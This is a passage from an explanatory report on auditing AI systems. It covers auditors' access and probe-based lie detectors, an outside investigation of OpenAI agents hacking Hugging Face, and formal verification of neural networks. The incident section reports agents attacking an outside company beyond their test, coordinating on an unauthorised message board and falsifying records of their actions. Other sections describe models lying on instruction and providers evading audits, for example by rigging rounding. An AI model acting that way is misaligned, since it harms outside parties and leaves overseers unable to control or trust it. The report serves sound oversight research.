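The disagreement is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Queries are easiest to defend for estimating averages such as approval rates, but auditors have the strongest case for access to the weights when they need to prove worst-case claims, which they can rarely do with queries alone.

Providers object that more access would expose trade secrets and personal data and help others copy their models. Some laws support them. California's privacy act, for example, doesn't require businesses to divulge trade secrets in its risk assessments. But withholding the weights doesn't remove these risks, because outsiders have used ordinary query access to work out features of models' designs, extract training text and train imitations on the models' answers.

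Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could send their analysis code to the provider's servers, or work in a secure room on its premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. The weights would stay with the provider, but it would still have to check what information leaves, since an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from some kinds of intermediate results.

### An experiment with artificial auditors

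In November 2026, Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen (of Cen and Alur) and Daniel Ho published *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which measures how much each additional piece of access helps an auditor. In place of the auditor, a small neural network called the probe receives whatever the auditor would see and predicts the answer to the audit question. The researchers know the right answers, so they can train the probe on some cases and score it on others.

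The paper varies three resources: access to the model, the number of queries, and compute, measured by the number of parameters in the probe. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds the probabilities or raw score behind the output. Further levels add the hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of the calculation, starting with those nearest the output.

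| Audit question | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the demographic parity gap? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Did the provider return the model's answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 |
| Is this reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100–3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200–30,000 |

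The score for the second and third questions is the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The researchers train probes for every combination of resources and draw level curves connecting combinations with equal scores, which show how much of one resource an auditor could trade for another. On the language model Mistral, a probe trained on 3,000 replies with their word probabilities scored 0.88, and so did a probe that was trained on only 180 replies but could also use one of the model's hidden layers. An auditor of Mistral could therefore make up for the missing layer with about 17 times as much data. On Qwen, no amount of data in the experiment made up for it. A probe with access to one hidden layer scored 0.98 after 100 transcripts,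 while a probe without it reached only 0.88 after 3,000.

### Fairness gaps and false answers

More access to the model made little difference to the fairness estimates. It reduced the average error by one to three percentage points, while a larger probe reduced it by two to ten points, and more queries reduced it by four to ten points if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. The small effect of access makes sense because the fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor sees even with the least access.

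The effect of compute probably reflects the limits of probes more than those of auditors. An auditor can subtract one group's approval rate from the other's without training a network, but a probe has to learn that calculation from examples. With 100 queries, the probe's input is 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had only one or two neurons per layer to process them. More queries do help, but the experiment stopped at 50 per group, where a direct estimate of the difference has a standard error of about ten percentage points if approval rates are near 50%.

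For the second task, Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated a provider that returns the model's response to a different input. In the loan example, the bank would answer a query about one applicant with the model's decision on another. With only the yes-or-no decision, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of the amount of data or compute. Adding access to the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, then the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle one by almost nothing and the first one by 0.05. With all of this access, the probe averaged about 0.69 across all amounts of data and compute. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

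These figures depend on how carefully the provider cheats. The simulated provider chose a similar input with the opposite decision and a similar level of confidence. When it instead chose the nearest input with the opposite decision, regardless of confidence, the raw scores were close to zero, and an auditor with access to them could detect the cheating almost perfectly.

Access to hidden layers wouldn't expose a bank that ran a separate, fair model for the auditor. Every layer would match the query, because the fair model would have processed it. To detect this, the auditor would still need evidence of which model the bank uses for its customers.

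### Lies told on instruction

The lie detectors analyzed transcripts in which a user asks a language model whether a statement is true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city." Hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The probe receives the question and the reply but not these instructions. The scores below are for the largest probes, averaged over the four models.

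| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Almost all the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. In tests with smaller probes and 3,000 transcripts, the text alone gave a score of 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model might not suit another.

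The detectors did much worse on other kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, users who said they wanted to build a weapon asked a multiple-choice question, and the model lied by picking an answer it had not given under neutral conditions. The detectors scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral in this test, no better than guessing. With access to hidden layers, more training data made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse on average.

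Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which affects the hidden layers even though it isn't part of their input. An auditor looking for lies that nobody requested should therefore put more weight on the 0.67 than on the 0.99.

### How far the results reach

The classifiers in the first two tasks have five input features and were trained on synthetic data. Each has 865 parameters, calculated from its layer sizes. The largest fairness probes were more than 200 times bigger than the models they audited. A commercial language model would instead be much larger than the probe, and its hidden layers might be much harder to interpret.

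The probes also relied on a training set that few auditors could get. The researchers trained them to estimate fairness gaps using 1,155 similar models whose gaps they had already measured. An auditor of a bank has one model and doesn't know its gap.

According to the paper, each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because a better method might get more from the same resources. This matters most where access appeared to add little. On Mistral, much of the apparent benefit of deeper layers probably came from compression. Deeper layers raised the best probe's score from 0.96 to 0.99, but the probes used a compressed version of each layer, and ordinary logistic regression on the uncompressed first layer already scored 0.99.

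The experiment also leaves out most of what Casper and colleagues want white-box access for. It only used probes to read hidden layers, and didn't involve fine-tuning the models, studying documents or using gradients to search for failures. The results therefore support Cen and Alur on estimating averages, but they don't test the claim that auditors need the weights to find rare failures. The paper recommends that rules specify access, data and compute together for each purpose of an audit. This seems right even if none of the numbers carry over to larger models.

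### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test. Goyal, Cen and Ho cite the outside investigation of the incident as an example of investigators having limited authority. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

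The investigators' own account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), confirms these restrictions but describes the access more favourably. Two investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had planned to stay for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice. OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

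The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Querying the model afterwards could hardly have established this. Records may be more useful than access to the weights for investigating an incident that has already happened.

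Data and compute mattered here too. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later got a broader set, which led them to revise their report substantially. OpenAI also raised their rate limit for analysis with its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and they used about $400,000 of free credits.

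Even so, there was far too much material for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the model made errors, and METR can't rule out that the model misled them. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because agents had falsified records of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts.

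The limits on scope were more serious. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI had also proposed one of the seven questions, whether the nature of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as July 7 to 13. METR says the period formally began on June 26, but nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13 and was out of scope. The investigators could describe one week in detail, but they could not tell a regulator whether OpenAI had taken adequate precautions.

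Goyal, Cen and Ho overstate slightly when they call this the sole external investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, who helped validate its main findings.

METR took no payment apart from the credits, and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report marks. The investigators also acknowledge that they made some editing and redaction decisions partly because the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

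In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. The interviews at OpenAI support this. Chiodo also said that auditors who share an office and a social life with the staff find it harder to criticise them. This is a reason to give auditors a legal right of access, so that their access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

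## Proving properties of a neural network

An auditor who has a model's weights can sometimes prove a worst-case claim. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes such a claim as

for every x in X, f(x) is not in S

Here X is a set of inputs and S is the set of outputs that would break the specification. In the best-studied case, local robustness, X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel value, and S contains every output that would change the photograph's class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can rise by one brightness level, fall by one or stay the same, X contains 3³⁰⁷² images, more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, which is too many to test one by one.

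### Bounding an output by hand

Verifiers calculate with whole ranges of numbers instead of single inputs. The following small network shows how this works and where it goes wrong. It uses ReLU, a common step in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x

If x is positive, y = x − 0 − x = 0. If x is negative, y = 0 − (−x) − x = 0. The output is therefore always zero, but a verifier has to prove this without trying every x.

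Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, keeps only the lowest and highest values of each term. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1. The lowest possible total is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 and the highest is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. This range is sound, because y never leaves it, but it is far too wide. y could equal 2 only if x were 1 in the first term and −1 in the last.

A zonotope avoids much of this error by recording which quantities depend on each other. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* defines a one-dimensional zonotope as the set of values c₀ + c₁ε₁ + … + cₘεₘ, where each ε ranges from −1 to 1. Two quantities that depend on the same input share an ε. In the example, x is simply ε₁. ReLU(x) isn't a straight line, but it always lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2 on this range, so the verifier writes it as ε₁/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4, where ε₂ covers the error. It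 treats ReLU(−x) in the same way, with its own error term ε₃. Then

y = (ε₁/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4) − (−ε₁/2 + 1/4 + ε₃/4) − ε₁ = ε₂/4 − ε₃/4

The ε₁ terms cancel, and the two leftover errors put y between −1/2 and 1/2. This technique, called bound propagation, carries ranges or straight lines through a network layer by layer. If the final range contains nothing in S, the property holds for every input in X, because the true outputs all lie inside that range. If the range overlaps S, the property is not yet proved or disproved.

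Splitting the problem at x = 0 removes the remaining error. When x lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so the verifier needs no error terms and gets x − 0 − x = 0. The other half works the same way.

| Method | Range for y |
|---|---|
| Intervals, no split | −2 to 2 |
| Intervals, split at zero | −1 to 1 |
| Zonotopes, no split | −1/2 to 1/2 |
| Zonotopes, split at zero | exactly 0 |

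### Branch-and-bound

The strongest verifiers combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch-and-bound:

1. The verifier calculates bounds on the output for the whole set X. If they rule out every output in S, it answers "holds".
2. Otherwise it searches for an actual input that violates the property. If it finds one, it answers "violated".
3. Otherwise it splits the set in two and repeats the procedure for each part.

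One split was enough in the example because both ReLUs switch at the same point. In a larger network, the neurons switch at different points. If a neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout X, the verifier can treat its ReLU as a straight line. Each remaining neuron may need a split, so n of them produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 10³⁰ for 100.

The actual number of cases is usually much smaller, because the verifier can stop splitting a case once the bounds prove the property for it. Tight bounds therefore save a lot of work, and so does a small X, because fewer neurons change sign within it.

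A verifier can also split the range of each input. Splitting the range of x into 200 pieces would bring even interval arithmetic to within 0.01 of the right answer. Splitting every input of a five-input network as finely would take 200⁵ pieces, or 320 billion.

### What NP-completeness implies

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. For NP-complete problems, checking a proposed solution is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. In verification, a solution is a counterexample, an input that violates the property, and anyone can check it by running the network on it.

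The proof builds a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose the puzzle requires "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then ReLU(c − a − b) is 0 if the values meet this requirement and 1 if they don't. The network adds up one such term for each requirement, and a few more neurons detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The property "no input of zeros and ones makes the total zero" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. One layer of ReLUs is enough, and *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) likewise notes that the problem is already hard for two-layer networks.

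Most computer scientists doubt that every problem in the class has a fast solution. If they are right, no verifier can settle every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. This doesn't mean that any particular network is hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles in a set of such puzzles with up to 100 variables. Trying every combination of values for 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

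A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A provider could do this to frustrate an auditor. Some training methods produce networks that are easier to verify, so a regulator who wants proofs may be more likely to get them by asking before the provider trains the model.

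### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In the main track in 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems, grouped into 24 sets, using cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, often of a minute or two. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, gained none for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that every set counted equally.

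α,β-CROWN won, as it had in the 2025 competition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It combines branch-and-bound with bound propagation on graphics processors. The α refers to adjusting the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten them, and the β to a way of using the information from each split. In 2026 it solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

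Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning the AI wrote most of the program. It beat several tools that research groups had developed over years. Bak also co-wrote the competition report, but the organisers have published the result files and scoring scripts, so others can check the ranking.

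The following table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five of the sets.

| Task | Network | Inputs covered by each property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million parameters | tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 93 | 6 | 1 |
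| Image classification with vision transformers | about 70,000 parameters, 2 or 3 layers | changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classification with VGG16 | 138 million parameters | changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs | generated rewordings of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The VGG16 result shows that verifiers can handle a network with 138 million parameters if the property is narrow enough. Some of its properties let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller, and their designers had simplified them for verification, yet verifiers left more than a third of the problems unsolved. The problems were harder than average because the designers had removed any that a basic method could prove, but they involved brightness changes of only 1/255,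 a single step that a person would not notice.

The collision-avoidance networks have only 300 neurons, but the properties checked cover large parts of the input space. Some of these properties originally took days to verify. Three tools have since solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

Memory is another practical limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard programs for bound propagation must fit the network's weights and all the coefficients of the bounding lines on a single graphics processor. They adapt methods from AI training to spread this data over several processors. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests a faster system for bound propagation on 44 networks, the largest with millions of neurons.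 Such improvements make each bound easier to compute, but they can't prevent the number of splits from growing exponentially.

### Wrong answers and checkable proofs

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. These included false claims that a property holds, which are failures of soundness, and reports of a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 wrong answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug.

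The organisers may have missed some false "holds" answers. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false "holds" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so this set was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so its 200 proofs deserve little confidence until someone confirms them.

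SoundnessBench, a set built to catch such errors, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer came from this set, as did eight of NeuralSAT's wrong answers.

An auditor could rely less on the verifier if the verifier also produced a proof that a much simpler program could check. For the small network above, the proof would list the two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, with the calculation that gives zero in each. The checker would repeat the calculations and confirm that the two cases cover the whole range. It wouldn't matter how the verifier found the split, or whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

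At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer presented a paper on generating and checking such proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, which currently requires evidence only for violations. One difficulty is that a proof can be much longer than a counterexample, which is a single input. The proof may have to cover every case that branch-and-bound examined, and there can be exponentially many.

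### Language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. Their attention layers compute how much each token draws on the others by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, then converting the results into weights that add up to one. Straight-line bounds are exact for sums but only approximate for products. Researchers are working on tighter bounds for these steps, for example in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

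In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved properties of two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Each attention head in a layer computes its own set of attention weights, and earlier research had found that these two detect repeated words. For 60 sentences in which a name appears twice, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would keep giving the most weight to the same token if the numbers representing the input changed slightly. For one head, they proved this for all 60 sentences with changes of up to 0.0005, and for 95% of them with changes of up to 0.001. For the other head, they could prove it for only one sentence at 0.0005. They could not prove it for either head at 0.002.

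Zhang and colleagues also certified the whole model's prediction of the next token, but this result is not a proof, because part of the error bound is estimated by random sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor of two. They also have a fully proved bound, but on a small test transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one. They searched for counterexamples to their certificates and found none, which supports the certificates but doesn't prove them. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. An attack search suggested that up to 91% might be certifiable.

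The permitted changes are also very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The certificates therefore don't cover replacing even one word in a sentence. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT (2026), a method by Duong, Le and Nguyen intended for large GPT models.

A verifier can list texts instead of bounding ranges of numbers, but the number of possible texts grows too quickly with length for this to work beyond very short ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier with only black-box access may, in the worst case, have to query a number of texts proportional to this total. The paper recommends restricting claims to sets of texts with a precise structure, such as those that follow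 a simple grammar. An auditor could describe the inputs to a form with fixed fields this way, but could hardly describe everything a user might type to a chatbot.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a probabilistic alternative that doesn't require tracing the network's arithmetic. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to turn an existing classifier into one with a robustness guarantee. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on them and returns the most common answer. If the image changes slightly, the noisy copies still come from almost the same distribution, so the frequency of the most common answer can't change much.

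Suppose the noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Then the answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values.

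The auditor doesn't know p and must estimate it from a sample. Suppose that σ is 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that the network gives the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies. The auditor can then state with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9993, which gives R = 0.80. With a million copies, all given the same answer, R would rise only to about 1.09. If a change of 0.80 were spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a VGG16 input image, each value would shift by about half a brightness level. The same guarantee covers much larger changes confined to a few pixels.

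The method needs only the original model's outputs, so it works for networks of any size and with black-box access. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the provider has to deploy that classifier instead of the original model. Each decision then requires many runs of the model, and the noise usually reduces accuracy. Text has no direct equivalent of slightly noisy pixels, so versions for language randomly replace or delete words and give guarantees of a different form.

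Voting can also protect against someone who plants harmful examples in the training data. The provider divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes the majority vote. One planted record can change only one model's vote. If 100 models vote 70 to 30, an attacker has to corrupt at least 20 of them to overturn the result.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends this idea to generated text, where changing one token affects everything that follows. The paper certifies that planted data can't force a particular harmful output. It doesn't require every token to stay the same, since many different answers are harmless. Certifying several tokens in sequence gives tight bounds but makes the model slow to answer, and training many separate copies of a large language model would be very expensive.

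### Local proofs and audit questions

A proof of local robustness shows that a decision stays the same near one input, whereas an auditor usually wants to know whether the decision is correct or fair. For example, a lending model that refuses every applicant is perfectly robust. If a model approves some applicants and refuses others based on income, its decision must change at some income, and applicants close to that income will fail a robustness test however good the model is.

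An auditor can instead report how often robustness holds in a sample. Image researchers already do this with certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. One network in the 2026 competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for pixel changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Each individual result rests on a proof, but these figures are averages, so the auditor again needs a representative sample.

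*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses global robustness, which covers a whole domain of inputs rather than the neighborhood of a single input. The model's decision has to change somewhere in that domain, so a useful definition must allow some changes, for example by exempting inputs on which the model has low confidence.

Verification suits the bank's loan model better than it suits most AI systems. A small network with about ten inputs is closer to the collision-avoidance networks than to a chatbot, and the bank's rules are easier to write down. An auditor might prove that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, or that changing only the applicant's recorded group never changes the decision. Both properties compare two runs of the same network, which the competition's standard specification format could not express until 2026. Neither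 proof would limit the gap in approval rates between the groups.

The sentence classification task in the table is the closest in the competition to a chatbot. Its small networks sort users' messages, for instance by whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each message into 30 numbers, which are treated as the coordinates of a point. The designers generated rewordings of a message and drew the smallest box containing their points, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN found a point with the wrong answer in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but there may be no sentence that produces those 30 numbers. It proved the property for the other 418, but a message worded in a way the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box.

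## From the verified network to the running system

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN treats a network as a function on the real numbers, where arithmetic is exact. But computers store numbers with limited precision and round after almost every step, so the bank's customers deal with a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The network is also only one part of the system they use.

### The order of additions

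Double precision, a common 64-bit number format, can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion. Just above that, it can store only even numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity show how this affects a simple sum on a computer that rounds down and works from left to right:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In the first line, the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer rounds it down to 2⁵³ and loses the 1. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added. The result also depends on the format. In 32-bit single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1.

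Errors in ordinary sums are much smaller but depend just as much on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes adding eight numbers between −1 and 1 in 10,000 random orders. The correct total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. A neuron may add thousands of products, and the next layer then takes the rounded result as input.

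### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, given its hardware, number format and order of operations. The same input can produce different outputs if the order of operations varies from run to run.

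Many verifiers protect themselves against their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. That is enough for theoretical soundness. Szász and colleagues prove two results about what it achieves in practice, using interval arithmetic on a plain sum:

- If the verifier adds the numbers in the same order, format and rounding mode as the deployed computer, its range contains the computer's result.
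- If the deployed computer may use any order, there are numbers and an order for the verifier that give a range too narrow to contain every possible result.

The earlier sum illustrates both. A verifier that calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 never rounds, so its range contains only 1, but a computer that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ returns 0. A verifier that uses the second order has to widen the intermediate result to the range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, so its final range is 0 to 2, which contains the results of both orders.

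There is no known simple rule for choosing a safe order. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, for example, doesn't always produce the lowest possible total. Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding the order with the lowest or highest total is NP-hard. Their two results also hold for zonotopes.

Szász and colleagues built digit-recognition networks that behave normally in one computing environment and misbehave in another. Some of them classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. The researchers then used 100 images to test eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a forerunner of the 2026 competition winner. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the images.

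All eight verifiers failed when the network's behaviour depended on the number format. When it depended on the order of operations, all eight passed the easiest of three tests, four passed the second and none passed the hardest. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the second test to luck, because the methods do not guarantee them. They observed misbehaviour in the number-format tests. The network in the hardest order-of-operations test never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, so the verifiers' failure there shows a gap in the guarantee.

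### Honest and dishonest networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The certifier in this study uses the margin m, which is the lead of the network's top score over another score. It multiplies the permitted change to the input, ε, by a constant L that limits how fast the margin can change. If

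m > L · ε

for every competing score, no permitted change can alter the answer. The certifier's code is formally verified and calculates in exact fractions, but it assumes that the network does too.

On three ordinary image networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search found none at the sizes researchers normally test, which are at least 0.14 on the same scale. Murray then altered the networks' weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a network that classifies small photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

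Rounding is thus a minor problem if the provider is honest, but a dishonest provider can make it a serious one. An auditor who uses formal verification because the provider may be dishonest can't ignore rounding.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. Suppose the bank approves every applicant who scores at least 0.5, and a verifier proves that the exact score of every applicant in a certain set is at least 0.502. If rounding can change a score by at most 0.001, the computed score is at least 0.501 and these applicants are still approved. If rounding could change it by 0.003, the proof would not guarantee their approval.

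Murray's own certifier applies this idea by requiring

m > L · ε + δ

where δ limits the combined effect of rounding at the original input and at any input within ε of it. The stricter test certifies fewer images or records, but running the network once in 64-bit precision can tighten δ and recover some of them.

| Task | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified for 32-bit arithmetic | With 64-bit measurements |
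|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Images of clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle-physics records | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The certifier takes a few milliseconds per input and rejects every false certificate that Murray found. However, it certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and AI hardware often uses 16 or even 8 bits. It also doesn't cover operations that hardware makers have fused or customised for speed, which large models rely on. *TAO* (2025) bounds the rounding error of each operation separately, because carrying the bounds through a whole deep network is impractical. This makes it possible to check single operations on different devices, but gives no bound on the final output.

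Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit, such as 1/65,536, so additions are exact as long as no total becomes too large for the format. Multiplications still need rounding, and *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the error of each at about one unit. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (2023) addresses how to choose the lowest precision that keeps the total error within a set limit. Szász and colleagues mention this approach as a possible route to practical soundness.

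Many providers convert networks to low-precision integers to save money. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) calculate how far the converted network's output can differ from the original's. They tested their method on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Its error bounds were 70–85% narrower on average than those of an existing method for the two smallest ranges of inputs, but the existing method was better for larger ranges. An auditor could subtract such a bound from the margin proved for the original network, as in the loan example.

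A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. This can reveal errors that don't appear in the mathematics. SoftSign, a function used in some networks, is x / (1 + |x|), which always rises as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.93749994 for 15.000003. If the score depended on income through this function, a slightly higher income could lower the score. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues tried eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest.

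### Counterexamples at the boundary

Rounding also makes it hard to judge whether a counterexample is valid. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that missed the required conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a property covers inputs up to 1.1, and a tool submits 1.10001 as a counterexample. The property doesn't cover that input, so if it were accepted, one tool could receive credit for refuting a property that another had correctly proved.

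For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet the conditions exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid, and any proofs reported by other tools were rejected. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still got full points, but other tools' proofs were still accepted.

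The second rule protects tools that find a violation that is real in exact arithmetic but disappears when the reference program rounds. The organisers acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so borderline verdicts depend on which program they chose. An auditor has the same problem and could at least name the program, version and hardware used for each result.

### The same prompt, different answers

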